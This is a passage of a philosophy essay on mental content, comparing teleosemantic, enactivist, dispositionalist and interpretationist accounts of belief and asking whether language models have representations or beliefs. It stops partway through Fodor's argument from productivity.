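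Shea's reply to Egan succeeds on the point she raised. The causes of an animal's success do not depend on our interests any more than other biological facts do, and his rule picks them out. But he has not shown that his rule, rather than Neander's, determines what "content" is. Neander's rule also picks out an objective fact, namely which features the cells evolved to respond to. Shea defends his rule by arguing that it explains why behaviour succeeds and fails, which he takes to be the main use of the notion of representation. An Egan-style deflationist will notice that this defence again relies on a purpose. But here the purpose determines which of the two facts someone asks about, and once they have chosen, the answer does not depend on them.

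### How much precision a realist needs

Orlandi instead accepts that the toad's content is imprecise. She argues that some attributions are still better than others (nobody thinks that the toad's cells represent the moon), because what a state could plausibly represent depends on how the mechanism works and on the system and environment it works in.

When a fly is there, all three readings make the state accurate. When the cells fire with nothing there, all three make it mistaken. The readings differ only in unusual cases such as the pellet. A realist can say that the state is true when there is a fly and false when there is nothing, and that there is no fact of the matter about whether it is true when there is a pellet. Many English words are like this. For example, "tall" has a meaning even though some people are neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall.

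This is a reasonable answer to step 5, but it requires the realist to give up one part of strong content to keep the rest. How much this matters depends on the creature. A toad that kept swallowing pellets all afternoon would give us no basis for choosing between "food" and "small dark moving thing". A toad that learned to leave pellets alone after a few bad meals would give us some reason to prefer "food". Maria, who believes that the library closes at six, has far more ways of showing what she means. If she hears that the guard now turns his key at half past five while the library stays open, she will still plan for six. The toad is close to the worst case for determinate content, so philosophers should be careful about generalising from it to beliefs. Realists should be careful too. Shea deliberately sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases, so his success with frogs and rats would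 not show that the same approach works for Maria.

### Whether information can be true or false

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think the search for the toad's content is mistaken from the start. In their book *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), they argue that simple minds respond to their surroundings without representing them. Their main argument is the "hard problem of content". As Salis (2022) summarizes it in *The given and the hard problem of content*, a naturalist can accept covariance relations, but these do not constitute content. Two things covary when changes in one reliably accompany changes in the other. Tree rings covary with a tree's age and so carry information about it, but they are not true or false. A richer kind of information, which could be true or false, would already be content, so a theory that started from it would assume what it was supposed to explain.

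Miłkowski agrees that covariance is not content, because covariance is symmetrical and representation need not be. If a tree's rings covary with its age, its age also covaries with its rings. But when a toad's brain cells represent a fly, the fly does not represent the cells. Still, he says that Hutto and Myin have refuted a theory that hardly anyone held. Dretske, Millikan and Fodor all added something to covariance, and Miłkowski thinks that together they had solved the problem decades earlier.

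Hutto and Myin's answer to this, at least where the addition is biological function, is that a norm of functioning well is weaker than a norm of truth. A heart that stops has failed to perform its function, but it has not been inaccurate about anything. Natural selection doesn't favour accuracy as such, either. If missing a meal harms a toad more than a wasted snap does, selection may favour cells that often fire when there is no prey.

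That is right about hearts, but the success of the toad's cells depends on a particular condition outside the animal with which they are correlated. When the snap fails, it is often because there was no fly where the toad aimed, and it is natural to call the state inaccurate. Hutto and Myin prefer to speak of signs without content, so they need to explain what refusing to attribute content adds. The online essay *Radicalizing Enactivism?* remarks that their proposal sounds much like the view Stephen Stich defended in 1983, before teleosemantics, when doubts about representation were more justified. *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism* presses Aristotle's question of how perceiving something differs from merely being affected by it, as hair is when the sun warms it.

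Language causes Hutto and Myin more trouble. They accept that sentences are true or false, and Miłkowski accuses them of a double standard, because it is no easier to give a natural account of truth for sentences than for brain states. If they applied their argument to both, they would have to conclude that nothing is true, including their own theory. They could reply that people correct one another's statements, and that this shared practice supplies a norm of truth that toads lack. The reply is fair, but it also bears on AI, because a language model, unlike a toad, develops entirely inside that practice. People write the text it learns from and often judge its answers.

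### Functions from training

According to teleological theories, only systems with the right kind of history have content, and language models did not evolve by natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is similar enough. Weight settings that reduce errors tend to persist, just as traits that help an animal survive do. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, since the training program adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the error. They think this difference doesn't matter, because under both processes it is clear what it means for something to work as intended.

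They seem right about this, and they don't need the comparison with evolution. Shea counts learning from feedback as a separate source of functions, and training is much more like learning than like evolution. But the comparison doesn't show that any given state has a function. Natural selection did not keep hearts for their thumping noise, and a network will contain by-products too. Millière and Buckner add that even a state that clearly affects what a model does may be only a link in a causal chain. To say that the state can be mistaken, one needs a theory of what it is supposed to do.

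Suppose some state in a model leads it to put "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and that training strengthened the state for this reason. The state correlates both with where the tower is and with what people write after those words. Just as the toad's state could represent flies or small dark moving things, the model's state could represent the tower's location or the text that people write.

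### About the world or about text

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything to the computer itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written in Chinese. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters, never to an actual horse or house. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about language models, which calculate with vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They distinguish five senses of "grounding" and argue that the central one is whatever connects a representation to the thing it refers to.

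Language models have some causal connection to the things they represent. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes the model. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a representation need not be caused by what it represents. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm because falling pressure causes both. People also refer to quarks and ancient cities that they know only through books.

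A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) suggests that this is not enough. A very clever octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages that two islanders send each other. Then one islander describes a catapult she has invented. The octopus has never seen a catapult, or even a tree, and Bender and Koller think it would not know how to reply. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm opinion about the octopus. They say that it carries information about the catapult but that the story does not specify whether it has an inner state with the right structure or history. They also think a sufficiently clever octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as physicists do about particles they cannot see.

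Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history of selection as well as a causal link, and the original training in next-word prediction seems unlikely to provide the right history. If somebody had moved the Eiffel Tower to Lyon and every text had stayed the same, training would have gone exactly as it did. By Shea's test, the content therefore seems to be about the text rather than the tower. Food keeps a toad alive whatever the toad's eyes can detect, but the tower's location affects the model's training only through what people have written.

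For this reason their main argument concerns later training, in which developers train chatbots to be helpful and accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière write in a 2026 post on *The Vector Grounding Problem* that success in this training depends on how the world is. A state that leads to true answers survives because it carries information about what those answers are about. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them about which kind of grounding matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

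One objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is that when people rate the answers, a false answer that the raters believe is rewarded as much as a true one, so training may select for states that track what raters will accept. They could reply that children learn the word "dog" from adults' approval without its coming to mean "what adults approve of calling a dog", but the comparison is limited because children also encounter dogs themselves. The argument is stronger where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, for example when a model has to write a program that passes its tests. It is weakest for questions on which raters can only judge whether an answer sounds right.

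A model trained only to predict the next word may still have inner states with contents about the world. The second part of Shea's theory covers states in the middle of a calculation. In one of his cases, an animal reaches for a moving object, and its brain works out the object's direction from signals about colour and local movement. Only the direction explains why the reach succeeds, but the earlier signals still represent colour and local movement, because those conditions explain how the later state comes to correlate with the direction. Similarly, facts about the world help explain why people write what they do. If a model's inner steps parallel those facts, and the parallel explains why its predictions are correct, Shea's theory would give those steps contents about the world, even though the final result concerns a word.

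Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively defend a similar conclusion for narrow domains such as board games, where keeping track of the board helps a model predict the next move. Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 experiment in which Shai and colleagues trained small networks on sequences generated by a hidden mathematical process. The researchers found an orderly record inside the networks of how probable each hidden state of the process was. The experiment used toy systems, and a hidden mathematical state is very different from a tower in Paris, but the result shows that a network can learn about the source of its data by learning to predict the data.

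Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that adding a camera would not settle the matter, because a model that takes in images may still represent only patterns of pixels. Nor, they argue, does attaching a language model to a robot ground the model's states if a separate system controls the movement. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training ties images, words and movements to whether an action succeeds. A reader of their post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the settings of simple industrial controllers so that they guide successful behaviour. If that is enough, many machines have states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this more easily than it might seem, because they do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding or a mind.

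### Four families of theory and a language model

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude in favour of representation in language models, citing separate evidence for each family of theory. To show that a model's activations carry information, they cite experiments in which a probe reads facts off them. To show that the activations have causal power, they cite interventions in which altering them alters the output. Fodor also required states to affect behaviour in ways that make sense as reasoning, and they report both successes and failures on this requirement. They appeal to training to show that the states have functions.

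Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence about structure is the most interesting for the question of a single content. In 2022 Patel and Pavlick tested GPT-3, a text-only model now several generations out of date. After seeing examples that matched the names of reddish colours with their numerical codes, the model could match names and codes for blues. Similarly, after examples of north and east on a grid, it answered correctly about south and west. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the model had a stable inner space of colours and directions, in which fixing one point helped to fix the others.

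But GPT-3 also handled the task when the researchers rotated the grid so that the words no longer matched the usual directions. This supports the claim that it had learned a structure, but it also suggests that the structure was not tied to left and right in particular, since a few examples were enough to attach it to something else. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that structure alone does not settle what a state refers to, and they suggest combining it with other conditions.

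Their argument has a gap where it combines the requirements of different theories. They say they are looking for states with truth conditions, but several of the requirements they examine are necessary for representation without being sufficient, according to the theories that impose them. A model could therefore meet each one separately and still have no such states. The theories may also assign different contents to the same state. On an informational theory, the "Paris" state carries information about the tower, while on a teleological theory its function may be to anticipate a word. Two theories that both count a state as a representation do not support each other much if they differ on what it represents. To show that a model has a state about the tower, one would have to show that a single state carries the information, affects the answer and is in the network because it does both.

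Othello-GPT, a small network from 2023 that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, comes closest to passing a test of this kind. Researchers could read the board position from its activations and change its predictions by altering those activations. Yet Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, permitting some moves and not others. The list of moves completely determines the position, and the games need never have been played on a physical board, so representing the board hardly differs from representing a complicated property of the list. They also cite 2025 work on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which researchers traced how the model combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. That work is better evidence about states that are about the world, although it bears more directly on how the states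 work together than on what they were selected for.

Goldstein and Levinstein also admit that their conditions come in degrees, and that a robot vacuum cleaner partly meets some of them. They suggest that when a model fails a test, its representations may be present but extremely complex and sensitive to context. This could be true in particular cases, but it would be unsafe to assume it in general, because almost any failure could then be explained by a representation that is hard to find.

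Still, their survey undercuts the common argument that language models represent nothing because several readings fit their states. Several readings fit a toad's states too, so a critic who accepts that toads represent flies cannot use this argument. Merely pointing out that models were trained to predict words would repeat the redescription fallacy. The survey does not settle which contents the states have, and Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that some of these contents match no human concept. A model's "Paris" state might track something that was useful in training but has no English word, in which case neither "the city" nor "the word" would be quite the right translation.

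## Belief as a pattern of dispositions

Eric Schwitzgebel, a deflationist about belief, takes a belief to be a pattern in how a person tends to act, think and feel. He thinks we can often tell what someone believes without knowing what any of her inner states represents. Egan accepts that there are inner vehicles and treats their contents as glosses, whereas Schwitzgebel leaves the study of vehicles to psychologists.

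His usual example is Cynthia, who believes that there is beer in her fridge. Some of her dispositions are behavioural, such as going to the fridge when she wants a beer and saying yes if a guest asks whether there is any. Some are cognitive, meaning that they concern steps in her thinking, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Others are phenomenal, meaning that they concern conscious experience. If she opened the fridge and found no beer, she would feel surprised as well as look surprised. These dispositions all hold only if nothing interferes. For example, Cynthia might keep quiet about the beer if the guest drinks too much.

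In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel acknowledges a debt to Gilbert Ryle, who in 1949 explained belief in terms of dispositions. Schwitzgebel's view differs from behaviourism because it includes phenomenal dispositions, which are dispositions to have certain conscious experiences. He compares believing to having a personality trait. Extraverts tend to like parties and talk to strangers, but few do so on every occasion, and people match the profile to different degrees.

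In *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022), Schwitzgebel allows that everyone who believes there is beer in the fridge might have an inner representation of beer in the fridge, just as scientists might one day find a switch set to "E" in the brain of every extravert. He denies only that believing consists in having that representation.

### Four commitments

Schwitzgebel's opponents are strong realists about belief, above all Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. His fullest case against them, *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), was published in final form in the 2026 collection *The Nature of Belief*. An excerpt from it, *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), attributes four commitments to these realists.

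- Presence: believing that there is beer in the fridge normally requires a representation with that content somewhere in the mind.
- Discreteness: apart from brief or rare exceptions, the representation is either there or not there. It can't be 23% present.
- Kinematics: rational action comes from beliefs and desires that interact causally because of their specific contents, or because of features of their vehicles that go with those contents. Cynthia's belief about the fridge combines with her desire for a beer, and she gets up. Beliefs also combine with one another to produce new beliefs.
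- Specificity: when Cynthia gets up, her mind has activated particular representations and not others with nearly the same content.

When Schwitzgebel posted an earlier version of this list online, Mandelbaum accepted it as a fair account of his position, with a few quibbles. For example, he wanted to adjust Kinematics because his theory does not require that desires exist. Other realists can accept fewer of the claims on the list. A realist who thinks that people navigate their kitchens with inner maps could drop Presence, since a map need not have a separate part that means "there is beer in the fridge".

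### A billion beliefs about beer

Cynthia gets up from the couch to fetch a beer. According to Specificity, there is a fact about exactly which representations caused her to do so. The cause could have been "there is beer in the fridge", "there is Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door", or "there are at least three cheap bottled beers in the usual place". Schwitzgebel imagines nine variables, such as location, brand, price, number and type of container, each with ten possible values, which gives a billion candidates. Cynthia would readily agree to any that fitted what she knows.

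Schwitzgebel calls this the Problem of Causal Specification. If Cynthia's mind stores all billion beliefs, then some exact number of them made her get up, whether one, 37 or 814,406. He thinks looking for the right number is no more sensible than looking for the one sentence that states the cause of the First World War. Cynthia's roommate had said that Cynthia believed there was beer in the fridge. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be absurd to scan Cynthia's brain and then tell the roommate that the real cause was a belief about Lucky Lager.

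A realist can accept the result of the scan and still reject the absurd conclusion. The roommate's explanation could be right but less specific, just as it is right but less specific to say that a bird broke a window when a pigeon broke it. The large number is also less of a problem than it seems, because a billion stored representations would be rival causes only if Cynthia stored that many, and realists have usually said that she stores a few and can work out the rest.

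Schwitzgebel considers another solution, that Cynthia has a single rich representation of her kitchen, something like a labelled map. He objects that such a map implies too much. If it contains a triangle, it implies that the triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees, but Cynthia may know no geometry. He also objects that nobody could hold the whole map in mind at once, so she must use only part of it, and the question of which part raises the original problem again. This second objection seems weaker to me, because when a driver uses one corner of a road map to find a turning, there is no puzzle about which corner it was.

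Before this dispute, between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, several realists proposed that people store a few beliefs and derive the rest, partly because nobody could store a separate record for each of the endless things we believe about the number of planets. They distinguished core beliefs, which a person stores, from tacit ones, which she can swiftly derive. For example, Cynthia might store "there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door". She could then derive that there are fewer than five bottles there, that there are fewer than six, and, since she knows that Lucky Lager is beer, that there is beer in the door.

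Schwitzgebel replies that this gives up most of Presence. If Cynthia stored even 1% of the billion, she would have ten million representations about one shelf of beer. So nearly all her beliefs must be tacit, and stored beliefs, supposedly the normal case, become rare. The realist then has to say that to believe something is normally to have a representation from which it swiftly follows, which counts too many things as beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if its digits add up to a multiple of 3. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Most readers who know the rule could have worked this out in a second, but it is odd to say that they already believed it, when they were only disposed to come to believe it.

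Schwitzgebel also warns that if a person stores two representations that contradict each other, everything follows from them, so she tacitly believes everything. This point is weaker, because people do not draw every conclusion that logic allows and may never bring the two representations together. The case of 112 is harder for the realist, who needs some principled limit on how much inference a tacit belief can require. Schwitzgebel doesn't need a sharp limit, because on his view a person can partly match the profile of a believer.

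Jake Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argued in 2018 that experiments can tell us which beliefs are core. Because inference takes time, someone who has stored "there are eight planets" should judge that sentence faster than "there are fewer than 127 planets". Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this delay from the time it takes to understand a harder sentence. But an experimenter could teach one group the first sentence and another group the second, then time both groups on both sentences, so that each sentence was equally difficult for both groups. This would not be a clean test, because familiarity with a sentence would also speed people up. Still, it suggests that the distinction is merely hard to test, which doesn't rule out its being real.

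### Half-believing

In college, Schwitzgebel knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Years later he could no longer recall it but would have picked it out of a list. Later still he would have done even that unreliably, and eventually he forgot the name completely. The belief didn't disappear at any one moment, and Schwitzgebel thinks a dispositionalist can say that for many years he partly believed that this was the friend's surname. His other main example is a man who sincerely says that women are as intelligent as men and would defend this in a debate, but who is surprised when a woman makes a clever remark at a meeting. The man acts in some ways like someone who believes in equality and in other ways like someone who doesn't, and Schwitzgebel doesn't think we need to decide what he really believes.

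Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that people store their beliefs in separate fragments. The philosopher David Lewis reported that he had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he didn't notice because he never used all three together. On their account, the man at the meeting has the egalitarian belief in one fragment, which he uses for planning and speaking, and a sexist belief in another, which affects his quicker reactions. They explain the forgotten surname by separating storage from access. Access comes in degrees even if storage does not, so the representation may still be stored in full while becoming harder to reach.

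Schwitzgebel thinks nobody can fully have two contradictory beliefs, just as nobody can be a complete extravert and a complete introvert. If someone says that the man believes both things, we still have to ask in what respects he acts on each. The answer is a list of his dispositions, which is how Schwitzgebel would have described him in the first place. He also points out that the storage view has led Mandelbaum to hold that a person who hears "dogs are made of paper" believes it, even while rejecting it, because the sentence has been stored and has started to influence her thinking. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that their theory conflicts with ordinary judgements about who believes what, but they would rather follow the science.

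Fragmentation seems to explain the Nassau Street case better than the surname case. Lewis relied fully on each of the three beliefs in its own setting, and their separation explains why he did not notice the conflict. In the surname case, both sides describe the same slow change, one as a decline in belief and the other as a decline in access to a belief. It is hard to think of anything about the forgetting that would show either description to be wrong.

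### Whether dispositions can cause anything

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's other main objection is that dispositions cannot cause behaviour the way beliefs do. A glass does not break just because it is fragile, since something has to hit it. Likewise, a disposition to fetch beer will not get Cynthia off the couch without some mental event to trigger it. They think the obvious candidate for that event is the activation of a representation.

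The comparison with glass does not by itself favour realism, because a stored representation also does nothing until something activates it. The more serious part of the charge concerns what underlies the disposition. If it is a brain state, the critics say, scientists have found no general rule about which brain states go with which beliefs. If it is a psychological state, it is presumably a representation, and the dispositionalist has adopted the rival theory without acknowledging it. If Schwitzgebel instead denies that beliefs cause anything, he can't explain inference, in which believing one thing leads a person to believe another.

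They add evidence that beliefs follow laws of their own, including experiments on sorting cards and on unconscious inference that bear on structured content. In a famous 1959 study of how people change their minds, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs, and then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that it had been fun. The students who received $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who received $20. The usual explanation is that lying for so little money conflicted with their belief that they were good people, so they came to believe that they hadn't really lied. This kind of evidence is less secure than it once seemed, because David Vaidis and colleagues repeated a related experiment in 39 laboratories and reported in 2024 that the students' freedom to refuse did not make the difference predicted by the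 theory behind this explanation.

Schwitzgebel accepts that some mechanism gets Cynthia off the couch and that it may involve representations. He denies only that it must contain a part for each belief we attribute to her. He takes no position on whether dispositions cause the behaviour that displays them, because philosophers who study dispositions disagree about this. Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, argues that philosophers should not distinguish what is real from what isn't in a way that rules out dispositionalism from the start.

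I think this answers the charge, but it limits what a belief can explain. "She got up because she believed there was beer in the fridge" now explains her behaviour in roughly the way that "it broke because it was fragile" explains why the glass broke. It still rules out her having got up for the ketchup, and we can infer from it what she would have done if she had known that the beer was in the garage. But it doesn't describe the mechanism, so we need psychology to explain why $1 changes a student's mind more than $20. Realists can also give up Fodor's version of the mechanism. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject Schwitzgebel's account but hold that people store beliefs in diverse formats.

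### Patterns that predict

Daniel Dennett came to a similar view by thinking about prediction. One way to predict a chess computer is to work through the physics of its circuits. Another is to assume that it works as its designers intended. The third, which Dennett called the intentional stance, is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules and the position, and then work out which move would be rational. Against a good program, this is the only method most people can use. According to Dennett, a system is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in enough detail.

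In his 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett reported a programmer's remark about a rival chess program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from how its rules worked together. If the programmer was right, Presence is false of that program.

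Fodor later answered that a system need not represent the rules it follows, but must represent whatever it is reasoning about. So he could say that the program only had a habit of bringing the queen out early, but really represented the positions it considered. That distinction is fair for a chess program whose code anyone can read, but it is harder to apply to Cynthia, since nobody has the code.

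People sometimes took Dennett to mean that beliefs depend entirely on the observer, and in "Real Patterns" (1991) he explained why they do not. His examples were patches of black and white dots. Suppose a patch has 900 dots in neat stripes, except that nine dots are the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. Saying "stripes ten dots wide" and listing the exceptions takes far fewer, because ten digits are enough to locate any dot, so the nine exceptions need only 90. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone notices the pattern. If half the dots were wrong, at random, no pattern would be left.

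Attributing beliefs to Cynthia is like mentioning the stripes, because it compresses a huge number of facts about what she does, with some exceptions. Dennett allowed that two observers might attribute somewhat different beliefs to the same person, each with a different list of exceptions, and predict her behavior equally well. In that case, he thought, no further fact would show that one of them was right. He held that the patterns are objective but accepted some indeterminacy about which beliefs a person has.

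Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, turn interpretationism into a more definite test. Attributing beliefs explains a system's behaviour well if the resulting predictions are accurate, cover a wide range of circumstances and are easy to derive. How well the attribution must meet these criteria depends partly on the alternative explanations. "The apple wants to fall" is easy to apply but predicts very little, and gravity is a much better explanation. If a person wants coffee, we can predict that she will buy a cup today, refuse a fifth one and perhaps want coffee again tomorrow, and nobody could derive these predictions from atomic physics.

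### The machine with a stored answer for everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that behaving intelligently is not enough for being intelligent. Programmers write down every sensible typed conversation that could fit into an hour, and the machine stores them all. Each time someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. For an hour, it answers as sensibly as a human being.

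Nobody could build this machine. If a person could type any of a million sentences at each of twenty turns, it would need answers for 10¹²⁰ different conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, and he judged it to have the intelligence of a toaster.

Interpretationists seem to have to say that Block's machine has beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald deny beliefs to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, even if it fooled someone for an hour, because treating it as a table of stored replies predicts its behaviour better, including its blunders. Block's machine makes no blunders during the hour, and no human could use its table to predict anything, so attributing beliefs to it is accurate and by far the easiest way to predict its behaviour. On this view, a machine with an unimaginably large table has beliefs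 and ELIZA, with its small table, does not, but it is hard to see why the size of the table should matter.

Dennett usually answered that such cases are impossible because there are too many possible conversations to store, so any real machine that conversed well would have to do something cleverer than look up its replies. He was right, and so the intentional stance won't mislead us about any machine we are likely to meet. But good conversation is then evidence of something else inside the machine, and Block could agree with that.

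Schwitzgebel has more grounds for denying that the machine has beliefs. It presumably feels no surprise, so it lacks the phenomenal dispositions, and it also seems to lack the cognitive ones. Suppose it types "there is beer in the fridge" and later "so there is beer in the house". A person might infer the second remark from the first. In the machine, each remark has its own entry in the table, and a programmer could change either one without affecting the other. So although Schwitzgebel describes his view as superficial, it involves more than outward behaviour, because whether a system has cognitive dispositions depends on how it gets from one state to another.

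A deflationist about belief could therefore require that the dispositions we group together as one belief have something in common inside the system, so that a single change could affect many of them. If Cynthia hears that her roommate finished the beer, she will stop going to the fridge, stop offering beer to guests and stop expecting to see it when she fetches the milk. To make a similar change in Block's machine, a programmer would have to edit an enormous number of entries one by one. This requirement is better than simply denying beliefs to any system that stores a separate output for every input, which looks like a rule made up for one case.

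I don't think this limit turns dispositionalism into realism about belief. The common cause could be spread through the whole brain, it could be partly present, and it need not have the content "there is beer in the fridge", so Presence, Discreteness and Specificity could all be false. But the limit does mean giving up the idea that outward behaviour alone settles what a system believes. A realist will then ask why we shouldn't also require structured content. The deflationist can answer that the limit has its own justification, because without a common cause it would be a coincidence that Cynthia's dispositions go together at all.

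### Language models as believers

A language model has too little storage to work like Block's machine. Even a network with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, has only about 10¹² bytes, far too few to hold a reply for each of 10¹²⁰ conversations. It may have memorised particular passages, but it can't have memorised an answer to everything. A limit that excludes lookup tables therefore does not exclude language models.

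Lederman and Mahowald use an imaginary professor to illustrate the case for attributing beliefs to language models. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may then say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. Its weights and training explain these answers in principle, but we can predict them much more easily by supposing that the model believes Lu is a French history professor. This method works even when the model invents something. If it claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put her office in Cambridge. If it constantly contradicted itself about her, the attribution would stop being useful, and an interpretationist would withdraw it.

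Schwitzgebel is more hesitant, because his account of belief includes conscious experience. Discussing ChatGPT with readers of his blog, he said he was disinclined to think it had beliefs, partly because he doubted that it was conscious and partly because it probably wasn't consistent enough. He uses the term belief* for belief without any conscious aspect. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural and cognitive dispositions. For belief*, only the doubt about consistency remains, and researchers can study consistency.

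They would need to look at more than a model's answers. Schwitzgebel distrusts questionnaires even for people, because what someone says about equality or about his children's happiness may not match how he lives. If a model says men and women are equally good at engineering but ranks identical job applications lower when they carry a woman's name, Schwitzgebel would place it between believing and not believing in that equality, like the man at the meeting. He expects good tests to disagree in such cases. Developmental psychologists argue about the age at which children know that objects still exist when out of sight, and each side tends to blame the other's methods. If children acquire the relevant dispositions one by one, an easy test and a hard test can give different ages without either being faulty. Two tests for beliefs* in a model could also disagree without either being faulty.

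Chalmers avoids the doubt about consciousness by defining quasi-beliefs only in terms of how a system's behaviour can be interpreted. His view, quasi-interpretivism, leaves open whether a quasi-belief is ever a belief. An interpretationist can say that it always is, but Schwitzgebel would want to know whether the system is conscious, and Fodor would have wanted to examine its internal structure. Block's machine has quasi-beliefs by definition, so finding them in language models does not tell us whether the models are more like us or more like the machine. The term is useful because people who disagree about belief can use it to describe the same behaviour, though it can't settle which of them is right.

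An argument from Lederman and Mahowald would go further. It begins with an idea they associate with the psychologist Alison Gopnik, that a language model is like a library or a printing press. It passes on what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. They defend this idea up to a point. A photocopy of a page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if someone made it by accident, because the name on it goes back to a person who wrote about him. The words in a model's output go back to its training text in a similar way. Whether the output makes sense also depends on whether the training text does (if developers had trained the model on gibberish, it would produce gibberish), and Lederman and Mahowald think this is enough for the words to form meaningful new sentences.

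A name that the model has just made up is harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a name for the person and give true facts. It told them about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and whose enemies executed him during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, though Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that nobody had used it for him in the training text. They also describe a task in which a model draws a picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until it drew them. On the standard theory, someone who introduces a name must intend it to refer to something, so if the model has intentions, they fully explain how these names refer.

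Lederman and Mahowald consider whether someone else's intentions could give the name its meaning, but each candidate faces a problem. They expect that models could invent names even without training on people's ratings of their answers, so the raters' intentions don't seem necessary. The developers' intentions are a doubtful source too, because one team might build a network for conversation and another might build the same network only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be strange if only the first produced meaningful names. The person who typed the request might supply the intention, but a random process could have produced the same request. The reader doesn't seem to supply the meaning either. If a frog evolved to croak only on nights before rain, with a sound just like the word "rain", we could learn about the weather from it, but it wouldn't be speaking English.

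GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is long out of date, but the argument depends on whether a model can do the task, and there is no reason to think later models are worse at it. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that the example is some evidence for beliefs and intentions. Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that language models have the intentions that meaning requires. If they are right, one can argue in reverse that the model intended nothing, so "Marion Starlight" does not refer to Robespierre, even though it seems to. Lederman and Mahowald are somewhat sympathetic to a limited version of this reply, which holds that most of a model's text is meaningful but the new names it introduces are not.

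We can partly test the claim that the model intended to refer to Robespierre. Saint-Just and Couthon also sat on the Committee and died on the same day as he did. Someone could return to the end of the model's description, ask it whom it meant, and repeat this a hundred times from the same point. If it named Robespierre every time, it may have intended to refer to him, or he may simply be the best match for the description. If it named Saint-Just in thirty of the runs, it would be hard to argue that it had meant one man all along.

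DeVita objects that attributing beliefs in this way over-attributes them, finding beliefs where there are none. Lederman and Mahowald can answer this in easy cases such as a thermostat, because saying that it "believes" the room is cold predicts nothing that a description of its switch doesn't. The objection is more troubling for language models, because part of the case for their having beliefs is that explanations of their inner workings are so hard to use. Lederman and Mahowald think this will remain so, and they compare such explanations to neuroscience, which hasn't stopped us from talking about people's beliefs. But if researchers did find a short, simple account that predicted a model's answers better than beliefs do, the model would turn out to have no beliefs by the interpretationist's test, even though nothing about the model had changed.

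## The case for structured mental content

An interpretationist can credit a system with beliefs without knowing how it works inside. Jerry Fodor thought that whether a system has beliefs depends on its inner workings. He held that people think in an inner language, and that to believe something is to have an inner sentence with that meaning and to use it in a certain way. If he was right, mental content is structured.

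### Sentences in the head

Fodor set out the language of thought hypothesis in a 1975 book, although William of Ockham had written about a mental language in the Middle Ages. The language of thought is distinct from natural languages such as English and Spanish. An entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares it to a computer's machine language and adds that creatures without speech could have one too.

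The inner language has a grammar. When someone thinks that the candidate from Trenton has a toupee, "has a toupee" is a unit of the thought and "Trenton has" is not, even though those two words are adjacent. Grammar also explains why "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise" have the same parts but different meanings.

On Fodor's view, Maria has the same inner sentence whether she believes or only hopes that the library closes at six, but she uses it differently. Philosophers often picture a "belief box" and a "desire box" that can hold copies of the same sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, warn that the boxes are not places in the brain. A sentence in Maria's belief box is just one she reasons from and acts on, and a sentence in her desire box is one she tries to make true.

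### Two arguments from what people can think

The argument from productivity starts from the number of thoughts that people are able to have.

1. People can in principle think an unlimited number of different thoughts.
2. They have a limited stock of concepts.
3. The only way to get an unlimited number of thoughts from a limited stock is to combine concepts by rules that can apply again to their own results.
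4. So people build their thoughts from parts by such rules.

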